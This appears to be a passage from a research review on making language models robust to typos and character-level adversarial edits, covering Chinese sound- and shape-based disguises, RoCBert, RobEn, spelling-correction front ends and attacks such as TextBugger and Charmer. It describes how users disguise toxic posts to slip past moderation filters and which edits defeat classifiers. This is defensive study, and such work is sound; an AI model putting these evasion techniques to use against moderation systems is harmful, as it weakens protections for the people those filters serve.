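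The two outputs can also agree and both be wrong. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared a language model that uses BPE with one that builds its token vectors from bytes, on 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts. The byte-based model had a slightly lower average KL divergence, 0.794 compared with 0.859. But for one prompt, the typo changed the BPE model's top prediction from *perfect* to *a*, while the byte-based model predicted *it* both times.

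Contrastive losses discourage a model from giving every query the same vector, but the other queries in a batch are usually about unrelated subjects, so the model rarely has to separate two queries that differ by one letter. The retrieval experiments measured scores on correct and misspelled queries, so they would largely miss cases where the model confuses two such queries. A direct test would use pairs of correctly spelled queries that are one edit apart but need different passages.

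## How does noise training work for Chinese and other non-Latin scripts?

Swapping, dropping, inserting and substituting letters makes sense in a script with a few dozen letters, where one wrong letter leaves most of a word intact. Chinese has tens of thousands of characters, each of which stands for a whole syllable, usually has its own meaning, and contains no letters to swap or drop.

Most people type Chinese by entering a word's sound in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and then choosing from a list of words with that sound. Others enter the shapes that make up a character. With either method, a slip usually produces real characters. In an example from *READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), someone wanted 里程 (lǐchéng, "mileage") but picked 历程 (lìchéng, "course of events"). The two words have the same pinyin apart from the tone, which people normally don't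 type.

A look-alike error replaces a character with one of similar shape. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) gives the pair 比 (bǐ, "compare") and 此 (cǐ, "this"). Scanning software can produce this error, though typing by sound doesn't. People also make such replacements deliberately to get words past a filter.

Most Chinese BERT models treat each character as one token, so a character error replaces one familiar token with another. The new token's vector is well trained but has the wrong meaning. An English typo, by contrast, typically breaks a word into rare fragments.

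Chinese also allows far more possible edits than English. One recent model's vocabulary includes 14,642 Chinese characters, which allows up to 1.19 million single edits to a 40-character text, compared with 5,964 for an average English sentence in SST-2. Nearly all of these edits would make no sense to a reader, so programs choose replacements from lists of characters that sound or look alike. Edits defined per word also need adapting, because Chinese has no spaces between words. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), which tests how faithfully models transcribe altered text, uses blocks of four characters instead.

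### Edits by sound and by shape

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, illustrate the main edits with 科比 (Kēbǐ), the Chinese form of the name Kobe.

| Edit | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sound | 克比 (Kèbǐ) | 克 differs from 科 in tone |
| Similar shape | 科此 (kēcǐ) | 此 looks like 比 |
| Splitting | 禾斗匕匕 | Two characters become four |
| Pinyin | kebi | Latin letters spell the sound |
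| Pinyin and a look-alike | keb1 | The digit 1 replaces *i* |

Chinese characters that look alike often sound alike, because many contain a component that hints at their pronunciation. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) lists replacing 赌 ("gamble") with 堵 ("block") as a look-alike edit, but both are also pronounced dǔ. The paper's program can also insert a symbol into a word or replace a simplified character with its traditional form. In a collection of disguised posts by real users, over 98 per cent fitted one of the program's six types of edit.

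People can easily undo many of these edits. For *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of how language models moderate disguised Chinese text, two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context. Some contained elements of other scripts, and others were split into parts. The annotators identified the original character 99.13 per cent of the time.

### Giving the classifier sounds and shapes

The characters 涩 ("astringent") and 色 ("colour") are both pronounced sè, so a reader recognizes 涩情 as 色情 (sèqíng, "pornography"). An ordinary classifier has no information about pronunciation. TextShield therefore represents each character with three vectors of equal length. It learns the first from the characters that usually appear near it, computes the second from a small image of the character, and takes the third from its pinyin. Since 涩 and 色 have the same pinyin vector, swapping them leaves a third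 of the representation unchanged.

TextShield also puts a translation network in front of the classifier to turn disguised text back into the original. For each task, Li and colleagues trained this corrector on 2 million pairs of original and altered sentences, which they generated with an attack program. The classifier itself therefore needs no noise training.

The system was tested on 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts that users themselves had disguised. The table shows what percentage of posts with one alteration a convolutional classifier detected.

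| Version | Abuse | Pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| With sound and shape vectors | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| With corrector | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| With both | 92.3 | 92.8 |

Indiscriminate flagging cannot explain the gain, even though a classifier could score 100 per cent here by flagging every post. On a separate test set with equal numbers of toxic and normal posts, the full system's accuracy was within 2 points of the plain classifier's.

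The sound and shape vectors alone added 26 to 30 points without noise training. However, these users had written their posts to get past other filters and were not searching for edits that would defeat this classifier. Such features helped larger models much less when those models were under attack.

### Adding noise in pretraining

Su and colleagues pretrained an encoder, RoCBert, on altered text. Their program edits about 15 per cent of the characters in a sentence, the highest rate that did not hinder human readers. It is more likely to edit characters in informative words, which it identifies by removing each word and measuring how much a separate language model's loss rises. After each edit to a character, the program has a 30 per cent chance of editing the result again, which is how *kebi* becomes *keb1*.

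RoCBert learns to predict hidden characters, as BERT does, and to give a sentence and its altered version similar vectors. The second task uses the same kind of contrastive loss as the training on misspelled search queries. The encoder also receives vectors for each character's sound and shape. RoCBert's training is noise-augmented training with a consistency term rather than adversarial training, because the choice of edits does not depend on the model's own errors.

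After pretraining, Su and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary task data, then attacked it with the program used in pretraining, with TextFooler, which replaces important words with others of similar meaning, and with Argot, which makes edits specific to Chinese. The table gives accuracy in per cent for sentiment classification of reviews and for natural language inference. ChineseBERT is useful for comparison because its pretraining includes sound and shape features but no altered text.

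| Task and model | Clean | Pretraining edits | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, BERT | 91.16 | 58.57 | 62.29 | 46.65 |
| Reviews, ChineseBERT | 91.01 | 60.07 | 65.73 | 47.78 |
| Reviews, RoCBert | 91.45 | 81.62 | 83.11 | 68.40 |
| Inference, BERT | 80.53 | 69.57 | 50.21 | 45.52 |
| Inference, ChineseBERT | 81.42 | 72.27 | 52.85 | 47.15 |
| Inference, RoCBert | 81.27 | 74.14 | 59.95 | 55.17 |

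Under attack, ChineseBERT did only 1 to 3 points better than BERT, while RoCBert did 5 to 23 points better. This suggests that training on altered text matters more than adding shape and sound features. An ablation on news titles, with much less pretraining, supports this. Removing the contrastive task lowered accuracy under the Argot attack from 44.59 to 33.75 per cent, while removing the shape vectors lowered it only to 41.86 and removing the sound vectors only to 42.08. However, removing one feature at a time may understate their joint value, because characters that look alike often sound alike.

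RoCBert's advantage was much smaller on messages that real users had disguised. Its accuracy in detecting toxic messages was 87.10 per cent, compared with 85.94 per cent for the best other model of the same size. The test set had only about 400 messages, so the difference comes to roughly five messages and could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, all the models had been fine-tuned on toxic messages, most of them disguised. Fine-tuning on some real examples of the noise may make noisy pretraining less important.

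### Adding noise in fine-tuning

Pretraining RoCBert took 64 GPUs and 2 terabytes of text. In *RoChBert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) instead added protection while fine-tuning an existing model. They built a graph of 7,707 characters with about 110,000 links between those that sound or look alike. An algorithm gives linked characters similar vectors, which the model combines with BERT's output.

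The training examples come from attacks on the fine-tuned classifier. An attack changes one word after another until the prediction flips. Conventional adversarial training keeps only the final text, but Zhang and colleagues get more examples from each attack by also keeping the intermediate versions, which the classifier still labels correctly but with less confidence. They generate the examples once, before robust training starts, so the edits target the original classifier rather than the classifier as it changes during training.

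An ablation on film reviews shows how the vectors and training examples work together. The TextBugger attack finds important words and replaces their characters with similar ones. The last two columns give its success rate when it can change at most 20 per cent of the characters and when it has no limit.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Success, 20% limit | Success, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.02% | 60.19% | 78.75% |
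| With character vectors | 93.05% | 50.32% | 71.53% |
| With attack examples | 93.85% | 48.01% | 68.01% |
| With both, simply joined | 94.15% | 19.36% | 73.16% |
| Full RoChBert | 92.75% | 29.22% | 36.36% |

Under the 20 per cent limit, the vectors and the examples together helped much more than either did alone, probably because the examples teach the model when to rely on the vectors. The full RoChBert has extra transformer layers to combine the two sources. It was better than the simple version only against unlimited attacks, which can change so much of a text that a reader may no longer understand it.

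Zhang and colleagues also trained on TextBugger's examples and tested with another attack, PWWS. On a second set of reviews, PWWS succeeded on 28.06 per cent of texts within the 20 per cent limit, compared with 67.66 per cent for unprotected BERT. Both attacks replaced characters with ones that sound or look alike and differed only in how they chose which words to change, so the result shows robustness to a new search method but not to a new kind of edit. Zhang and colleagues did not test split characters or inserted symbols, which they expect simple rules to filter out.

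Random edits of this kind barely affect some recent systems. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested a detector of harmful Chinese dialogue on 500 examples. Replacing half of the content words with pinyin lowered its F1 score (on a 0-to-1 scale) by only 0.0014, and replacing characters with similar ones raised it by 0.0110. The paper cautions against reading the increase as a real benefit and notes that only matched ablations could show which part of the system makes it robust.

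### Errors that people type and speak

Si and colleagues collected human errors for READIN by asking people to retype test sentences in pinyin at about 40 characters per minute, without correcting anything. Three people retyped each sentence, using different input programs. Ten speakers with different regional accents also read sentences aloud, and speech recognition software transcribed them. The edit distance between the typed and original sentences averaged 17 to 19 per cent of their length, probably more than in ordinary writing, where people can fix their mistakes.

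The noise-trained models learned from the original training set plus an equally large set in which a program had replaced random characters with homophones. The table shows how accurately, in per cent, each model decides whether two customer questions mean the same thing. RoBERTa and MacBERT are Chinese encoders similar to BERT. The average gives equal weight to paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

| Model, input and training | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Average |
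|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, typed, clean training | 42.75 | 81.87 | 62.31 |
| RoBERTa, typed, noise training | 48.31 | 76.56 | 62.44 |
| MacBERT, typed, clean training | 48.33 | 76.77 | 62.55 |
| MacBERT, typed, noise training | 53.21 | 74.41 | 63.81 |
| RoBERTa, spoken, clean training | 27.75 | 87.80 | 57.78 |
| RoBERTa, spoken, noise training | 39.76 | 78.26 | 59.01 |
| MacBERT, spoken, clean training | 26.68 | 87.88 | 57.28 |
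| MacBERT, spoken, noise training | 45.44 | 75.68 | 60.56 |

Noise training added 5 to 19 points of accuracy on paraphrases but lowered accuracy on non-paraphrases in every case, so the average of the two rose by only 0.1 to 3.3 points. Si and colleagues explain that the models treat shared characters as a sign of a paraphrase. Errors reduce the overlap between the two questions, which makes the models answer "not a paraphrase" more often. Noise training mostly shifts the answers back towards "paraphrase" and does much less to help the models distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases.

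Noise training did worse in a second task, finding the answer to a question in a passage. RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers fell from 60.84 to 53.04 per cent on typed questions, and MacBERT's fell from 56.71 to 54.05. Both models lost 8 to 10 points on clean questions. Typing errors lowered their scores by less than before, but only because their scores on clean questions were already much lower.

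One likely reason for the weak results is that people's errors differ from random homophones. People choose from a list of words as they type, so they tend to get the whole word wrong. Random substitution might replace only 毒 in 病毒 (bìngdú, "virus"), which yields a string that no input program would normally offer. Si and colleagues showed two judges pairs of sentences, one with human typing errors and one with random homophones, and the judges found the human errors more plausible 87.5 per cent of the time.

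Many typing errors produce words that do not sound like the intended ones. In a sample of 240 typed sentences, 44 per cent of the errors came from wrong pinyin. The other 56 per cent came from picking the wrong word from the list offered, and that word may also sound different, because people often type only the first letter of each syllable. One person typed *yjl* for 要尽力 (yào jìnlì, "must do one's best") and got 药剂量 (yào jìliàng, "dose of medicine"). A table of homophones cannot produce such errors, but a generator could if it simulated both the typed pinyin and the list of words offered.

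How a model represents characters may affect how much it learns from homophones. Si and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT with one whose tokenizer builds characters from units of sound. On typed paraphrases, noise training left the ordinary model at about 49 per cent but raised the sound-based one from 50.88 to 54.16. On spoken paraphrases, the ordinary model gained 4 points and the sound-based one gained 8. They reported this comparison only for paraphrases, so some of the gain may again come from the models answering "paraphrase" more often.

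### Japanese and Korean

Japanese writers also type sounds and choose from a list, so conversion errors resemble the Chinese ones. For example, a writer who wants 以外 ("except") may choose 意外 ("unexpected"), because both are pronounced *igai*. These errors therefore tend to replace a whole converted word. Si and colleagues mention a 2020 collection of Japanese typos from Wikipedia's revision history, which could supply such errors for training.

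Korean has an alphabet, but it packs the letters of each syllable into a block that computers usually store as one character. People press a key for each letter, so they tend to make errors in single letters, while most programs edit whole blocks. Typing 나무 (*namu*, "tree") without its last vowel produces 남 (*nam*), because the *m* moves into the first block. One missed key changes one character and removes another, which Levenshtein distance counts as two edits.

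A program that replaces whole syllable blocks makes very different errors. One test in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* replaces each syllable of a Korean word with another from a set of 11,172. Changing a single letter of 남 can produce at most 65 of these, less than 1 per cent, so a random replacement rarely resembles a typing slip. Training on such replacements would teach a model to guess words from context, but it would teach the model little about which syllables people confuse. A program could imitate typing errors more closely by taking the blocks apart, editing the letters and putting them together again.

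### Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Russian

In Hindi and Bengali, most vowels are signs that attach to a consonant, and computers store each sign as a separate character. The Hindi word दिन (*din*, "day") consists of *d*, a sign for short *i*, and *n*. Using the sign for long *i* gives दीन (*dīn*, "poor"). Bengali has the same pair, দিন and দীন, but they sound alike, so writers can confuse them. Swapping the sign with the *d* before it leaves the sign without a consonant, which a reader notices at once. A realistic noise generator would therefore treat a consonant and its signs as a unit when it swaps or deletes characters.

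Arabic letters often differ only in their dots, as ب (*b*) and ت (*t*) do. These two letters have two other keys between them on the standard keyboard, so a generator based on neighbouring keys would not swap them, but one based on shape would. Most texts leave out the optional marks for short vowels, so removing them from training text would prepare a model for normal spelling rather than for errors. Russian Cyrillic is much closer to the Latin case. Each letter is one character with its own key, so the four standard edits need only a different keyboard layout.

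Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge sentences with typos from MulTypo, their keyboard-based generator. On average, people found 9.67 of its 15 Russian sentences natural, compared with 7.67 for typos that ignored the keyboard. The scores were 9.40 and 6.67 in Hindi, and 8.87 and 6.20 in Bengali. Arabic was the one exception, at 6.00 and 6.60, so there is no sign that using the keyboard layout makes Arabic typos more realistic.

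These ratings measure how realistic the typos are, not whether training on them helps. Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test large language models and found them generally less robust in languages with less training data, but they did not train any models on its typos. Zhao and colleagues do describe one multilingual training method, proposed by Cooper Stickland and colleagues in 2023, which adds noisy text and a contrastive loss to the pretraining of multilingual encoders, much as RoCBert does for Chinese. It could be a starting point for these scripts, but the evidence here does not include separate noise-training results for Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Russian.

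## Is it better to correct the spelling first?

A front end corrects the text before it reaches the task model, so the model doesn't need retraining. Sperduti and Moreo report that industrial systems often work this way. Belinkov and Bisk tested the simplest version by using Google Translate on text with natural errors, before and after accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker for every error it found. The table gives the BLEU scores and the share of the lost BLEU that the spell-checker recovered.

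| Language | Clean | Misspelled | Spell-checked | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 18% |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 32% |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 | −8% |

In French and German, the checker often gave only one suggestion. In Czech, it often listed many inflected forms of a word, and the first was probably wrong in many cases. A wrong correction can do more harm than a typo, because the translator receives a correctly spelled word with the wrong meaning or grammatical role.

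Karpukhin and colleagues' training on random edits recovered a larger share of the loss than spelling correction did in all three languages, on errors from the same kinds of sources. The comparison is rough because the translation systems and the share of misspelled words differed, and a checker that chose better among inflected forms might have helped in Czech.

### Recognizing words from unordered letters

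An ordinary spell-checker looks for dictionary words a few edits away from the misspelling. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, instead trained a network to predict the intended word at each position in a sentence. The network receives each word as three vectors joined together:

$$x=\begin{bmatrix} b\\ i\\ e\end{bmatrix}$$

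Here b is a one-hot vector for the first letter, e is one for the last letter, and i counts the letters in between without recording their order. For *University*, b marks *U*, e marks *y*, and i records two *i*'s and one each of *n*, *v*, *e*, *r*, *s* and *t*. A recurrent network processes these vectors in sequence, so it can also use the preceding words when it picks one of 10,000 words for each input word.

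If a program first sorts each word's inner letters alphabetically, jumbling those letters does not change the model's input. The table shows the percentage of words each system restored when nearly every word contained an error.

| System | Inner letters jumbled | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchant, a common spell-checker | 57.15 | 37.01 | 88.54 |
| Character CNN | 17.17 | 21.30 | 35.00 |
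| Semi-character network | 98.96 | 85.74 | 96.70 |

The semi-character network did worst on deletions because they remove information. *Mss* could be *mess*, *mass* or *miss*, and *place* without its *l* is *pace*, another English word. The character CNN, which depends on letter order, did poorly even though it had trained on the same data.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that this test scored only words from the network's own vocabulary, so a recognizer with a vocabulary of only a handful of words could score 100 per cent. Rare words matter more when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker can look for words outside the recognizer's vocabulary.

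### What to do with unknown words

Pruthi and colleagues put a semi-character recognizer in front of a sentiment classifier. They made a random edit in each word of the training reviews and trained the recognizer to restore the original. This is noise-augmented training too, but of the corrector instead of the classifier. The recognizer knew 10,000 words and labelled the rest "unknown", so they tried three fallbacks for those:

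- **Pass-through** keeps the word as the writer typed it.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with *a*, which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- **Background model** asks a second recognizer, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on film reviews with each defence. The attacker makes either the most harmful single edit or that edit plus a second one.

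| Defence | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Open-source spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recognizer, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training, which repeatedly added edits that had fooled the current classifier, gained barely a point. An existing spelling corrector, After the Deadline, gained 21 points, and the recognizer with the neutral word gained 29.

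Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. From a ten-word review, a classifier learns from one label, which does not identify the misspelled word, while the recognizer learns to restore all ten words. Random augmentation used the same kinds of edit as the attacker, so a mismatch in the noise does not explain its failure. But it misspelled only one word per review, while the recognizer trained on an error in nearly every word, so some of the recognizer's advantage may come from seeing more misspellings.

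The input format also helps, because swapping inner letters never changes what the recognizer receives. The accuracy of BERT with the neutral-word fallback stayed at 88.3 per cent after one or two swaps. Insertions did the most damage, lowering accuracy to 78.0 per cent with one edit and 74.0 with two.

### Why the most accurate recognizer was not the most robust

The background model made the recognizer more accurate. With a random error in each word, it got 6.9 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 10.2 for pass-through and 10.6 for the neutral word. Yet the neutral word protected BERT best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can force on the classifier:

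$$S=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

The strings s′₁ to s′ₙ are the misspelled versions of a sentence s. W is the recognizer, V converts its output into the classifier's input format, and #ᵤ counts the distinct results.

Suppose a review calls a film *dull*, and an attacker can choose from six misspellings. Suppose also that the recognizer restores *dull* from *dlul*, *dll* and *dul* but does not recognize *dukl*, *duoll* or *duell*.

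| Fallback | Output for *dukl*, *duoll*, *duell* | Words restored | Distinct outputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | *dukl*, *duoll*, *duell* | 3 of 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Neutral word | *a*, *a*, *a* | 3 of 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Background model | *dull*, *doll*, *duel* | 4 of 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

The background model restores the most words, but its two mistakes produce two different sentences for the attacker to try. With the neutral word, every failure produces the same sentence, which BERT may still classify correctly from the remaining words.

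Measured sensitivities for classifiers such as BERT follow the same order, at 30.3 per cent for pass-through, 14.7 for the background model and 11.3 for the neutral word. A classifier that uses whole words treats all unknown strings alike, so pass-through and the neutral word are equally sensitive, at 11.3 per cent, and the background model is the most sensitive, at 13.1. The recognizer with the background model is the most accurate, but it protected the whole-word classifier least. Accuracy under one edit was 59.6 per cent with the background model, 63.2 with either of the other fallbacks and 58.6 with no defence.

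Sensitivity measures how many different outputs an attacker can cause, but not how harmful each one is. Replacing unknown words with *a* is fairly safe in film reviews, which usually express their opinion more than once. It is riskier when the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the unknown words are often names. On 200 such pairs, pass-through scored 84.5 per cent under one edit and the neutral word scored 82.5 per cent, a difference of only four pairs.

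### One code for similar spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reduced sensitivity further by not trying to find the intended word. Its method, RobEn, groups words that an attacker could turn into the same string and gives each group a single code. For example, *aut* could be *at* with an added letter or *aunt* with one missing. If *at* and *aunt* have different codes, *aut* can match only one of them, so an attacker can use it to change the code of the other. If they share a code, this edit has no effect, but the classifier can no longer tell the two words apart. Jones and colleagues call keeping the code unchanged under such edits stability, and keeping different words distinct fidelity.

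RobEn works in four steps:

1. It takes 100,000 frequent English words and links any two that can become the same string after at most one edit each.
2. It sorts the linked words into groups.
3. It gives a misspelling the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that could not have come from any listed word gets a code for unknown words.
4. It writes each group's code as the group's most frequent word, so that BERT can use what it learned in pretraining, and fine-tunes BERT on the encoded text.

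The simplest grouping puts all words connected by a chain of links together. This gives the greatest stability, but it merges *at* with *about*, which share no misspelling, because both have links to *abet*. The better method starts with each word in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that most increases

$$\Phi=-(1-\gamma)\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|\;-\;\gamma\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2$$

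The merging stops when no further merger would increase Φ. In the first sum, which covers stability, ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its permitted misspellings can produce. In the second, which covers fidelity, the vector v_w has a 1 in the entry for w and 0 elsewhere, and μ_c(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors in w's group. The weight γ, which Jones and colleagues set to 0.3, balances the two sums.

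For a group of two words with frequencies p and q, the second sum is 2pq/(p + q). Two words that each make up 1 per cent of a text add 0.01 to the sum. If one of them makes up only 0.001 per cent, they add about 0.00002. The method can therefore merge a rare word with a common one while adding little to the sum, but it avoids merging two common words unless they share many misspellings with other groups.

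Grouping also makes an exact robustness test possible. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word, which allows 431,842,320 versions of *the movie was miserable*. That is too many to run through BERT for every test sentence, but most of the versions have the same encoding. For 66 per cent of the SST-2 sentences, all permitted misspellings produced a single encoded text, so one run of the model covers them all. The table gives average accuracy over six language understanding tasks, in per cent.

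| Defence | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| Random augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| RobEn | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The figure for RobEn is exact, while the others come from a limited search and would probably be lower under a full one. RobEn lowers accuracy on clean text by 10 points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect corrector would be better, since it would keep every word distinct, but existing correctors make mistakes that an attacker can look for. RobEn also ignores context, though context might help it distinguish words within a group.

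### Limits on the attacker

Both defences assume that the attacker follows Pruthi and colleagues' rules against editing short words or the first and last letters of a word, edits each word at most once, and uses only lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the defences on SST-2 with their Charmer attack, allowing up to ten edits per sentence, and lifted one of these restrictions at a time. The table gives the attack success rate.

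| Rule lifted | Recognizer | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| First letter fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Last letter fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Short words left alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The recognizer was weak even with every rule in place, because ten edits give an attacker far more options than the one or two in the original test. RobEn remained almost perfectly robust until the attacker could use other characters or change the outer letters. Its guarantee still held, but only for the misspellings used to build the groups.

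Building the groups from a wider set of misspellings would extend the guarantee but reduce fidelity. If first letters could change, *bat*, *cat* and *hat* would all share misspellings, so the method would have to merge many more words or be less stable. The obvious remedy for the recognizer is to train it on the additional edits, though its input format would still give the outer letters special importance.

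Whether the rules are reasonable depends on what readers tolerate. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which readers looked at words for an average of 236 milliseconds in normal text, 244 with jumbled inner letters and 259 with jumbled beginnings. Readers are slowed more by changed beginnings, but can evidently still read the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word becomes unreadable.

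They conclude that adversarial training is the more promising way to make models robust. It did much better in their experiments, but against an attacker limited to one edit, while the recognizer and RobEn faced attackers allowed ten. A fair comparison would test every defence against attackers allowed the same number of edits and bound by the same rules.

### Names, slang and language models

In ordinary text, names and new words are often missing from a corrector's vocabulary, so it may "fix" a word that was right. In *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation*, Ai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) added spelling errors to WNUT-17, a set of social media texts, and counted the intact words and names before and after correction. At the lightest noise level, the dictionary-based checker Hunspell raised the share of intact words from 68.9 to 72.8 per cent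 but lowered the share of intact names from 44.8 to 43.6 per cent. A second corrector, natas, lowered the share of intact names to 22.6 per cent. At the heaviest noise level, few intact names were left to damage, and Hunspell raised their share from 13.1 to 22.0 per cent.

The benefit of correction thus depends on how many errors the text contains. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, reach a similar conclusion for recent translation models. Correcting the source text reduced the harm from synthetic noise without much loss on clean text, but it helped stronger models much less. It was also less useful on social media text, probably because such text contains too few errors to justify the risk of wrong corrections.

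Stronger models may gain less partly because they already do some of the correcting themselves. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies "typo neurons" in the middle layers of large language models. These neurons help recover the intended meaning from the surrounding text. The recovery is sometimes incomplete, so typos can still lower performance.

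Large language models can also correct spelling, and their knowledge of context should help with ambiguous errors. However, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) found discouraging results on a related task, correcting transcriptions of handwriting. The same model reduced errors on some datasets and added them on others, and all the open-source models made the transcriptions worse. These results may not carry over to typos, because handwriting errors are different and some transcriptions were so poor that little context remained. Newer models may also do better. The results mainly show that a model that writes fluently is not necessarily a reliable corrector.

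### Combining correction with noise training

A corrector normally passes on a single guess, and the task model cannot recover what the guess left out. Training both parts together can avoid this. Sperduti and Moreo describe two translation systems of this kind, by Passban et al. and Li et al., both from 2021. Each has one decoder that translates the misspelled sentence x′ into y and another that reconstructs the clean sentence x. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, which has the form

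$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{translate}}(x',\,y)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{correct}}(x',\,x)$$

The first term is ordinary noise-augmented training. The second adds the word-by-word signal that made the recognizer effective, without requiring corrected text as the translator's input.

TextShield, the Chinese moderation system, detected more disguised posts when it used both its corrector and its sound and shape vectors than when it used either alone, so a corrector and a more robust classifier can complement each other. In translation, however, Peters and Martins found that correction helped less the more robust the model already was. The two results are compatible if the benefit of correction depends on whether the corrector and the model fail on the same words.

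Pruthi and colleagues did not report results for a recognizer combined with a classifier trained on noisy text. The combination should help most with the pass-through fallback, which lets some misspellings reach the classifier. When the fallback instead replaces those words with the neutral word *a*, the classifier never receives the misspellings, so training it on reviews with some words replaced by *a* would be more useful.

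### When does each approach work better?

Correction is the natural choice when nobody can retrain the task model, or when many models share the same input. The corrector can be small and needs only unlabelled text for training. Sakaguchi and colleagues restored 98.48 per cent of jumbled words with a network of 50 hidden units and about 2 megabytes. Correction works best in languages with little inflection, on text with many errors and few names.

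The choice also depends on how common deliberate misspellings are. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, the neutral-word recognizer lowers accuracy by 2 points on clean reviews and raises it by 29 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 6 per cent of reviews contain a worst-case edit. RobEn lowers accuracy more on clean text. Going by the averages in *Robust Encodings*, it is more accurate overall than undefended BERT once about 14 per cent of inputs come from an attacker who can misspell every word, provided that the attacker makes only the kinds of edits the paper allows.

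Noise training is safer when a wrong correction would do more damage than the typo, as with names, slang and inflected forms. It also preserves information in the spelling. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of *allñow* for *allow*, which suggests a Spanish keyboard, where *ñ* is next to *l*. Correcting the spelling first would remove a clue that a system could use to identify the writer's native language.

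## Do large language models still need noise training?

Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, which includes typos, slang and unedited comments, so they may learn to handle misspellings without noise training. Most of the evidence that noise training helps comes from much smaller models trained on cleaner text.

### Translation without noise training

Peters and Martins compared four translation systems. OPUS, from a 2020 project, is a small transformer trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB (2022) has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. TowerInstruct (2024) is a language model with 7 billion parameters, based on Llama 2. GPT-3.5 is a commercial model, tested in its November 2023 version. The developers of the three open systems used no technique specifically for robustness. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-3.5.

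Peters and Martins put typos in 10 to 100 per cent of the words in a test set. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that estimates quality from the source, the translation and a human reference. For each system and kind of typo, they fitted a straight line:

$$\text{COMET}(p)-\text{COMET}(0)\approx s\,p$$

Here p is the share of words with a typo, so the slope s is the change in score if every word had one. The table gives the clean scores and slopes for English to French.

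| System | Clean score | Swap | Deletion | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| TowerInstruct | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The systems score within 1.1 points of each other on clean text, but swaps lower the OPUS score 16 times as much as the GPT-3.5 score. The gap in scores becomes large only at high noise levels. About 2 per cent of the English words in MTNT, the collection of Reddit comments, are misspelled, and at that rate the slopes for swaps imply a loss of about 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

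The ranking was the same on real errors. Peters and Martins translated English tweets, and versions of them that annotators had cleaned by hand, into German. About 7 per cent of the words in the original tweets differed from standard spelling. With OPUS, an automatic quality estimate was 6.54 points lower for the original tweets than for the cleaned ones. The gap was 2.73 points with NLLB, 1.74 with TowerInstruct and 1.15 with GPT-3.5.

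Size alone does not explain the improvement. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was almost as robust to swaps as the larger one, but M2M (2021), a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Peters and Martins could not identify what caused the difference.

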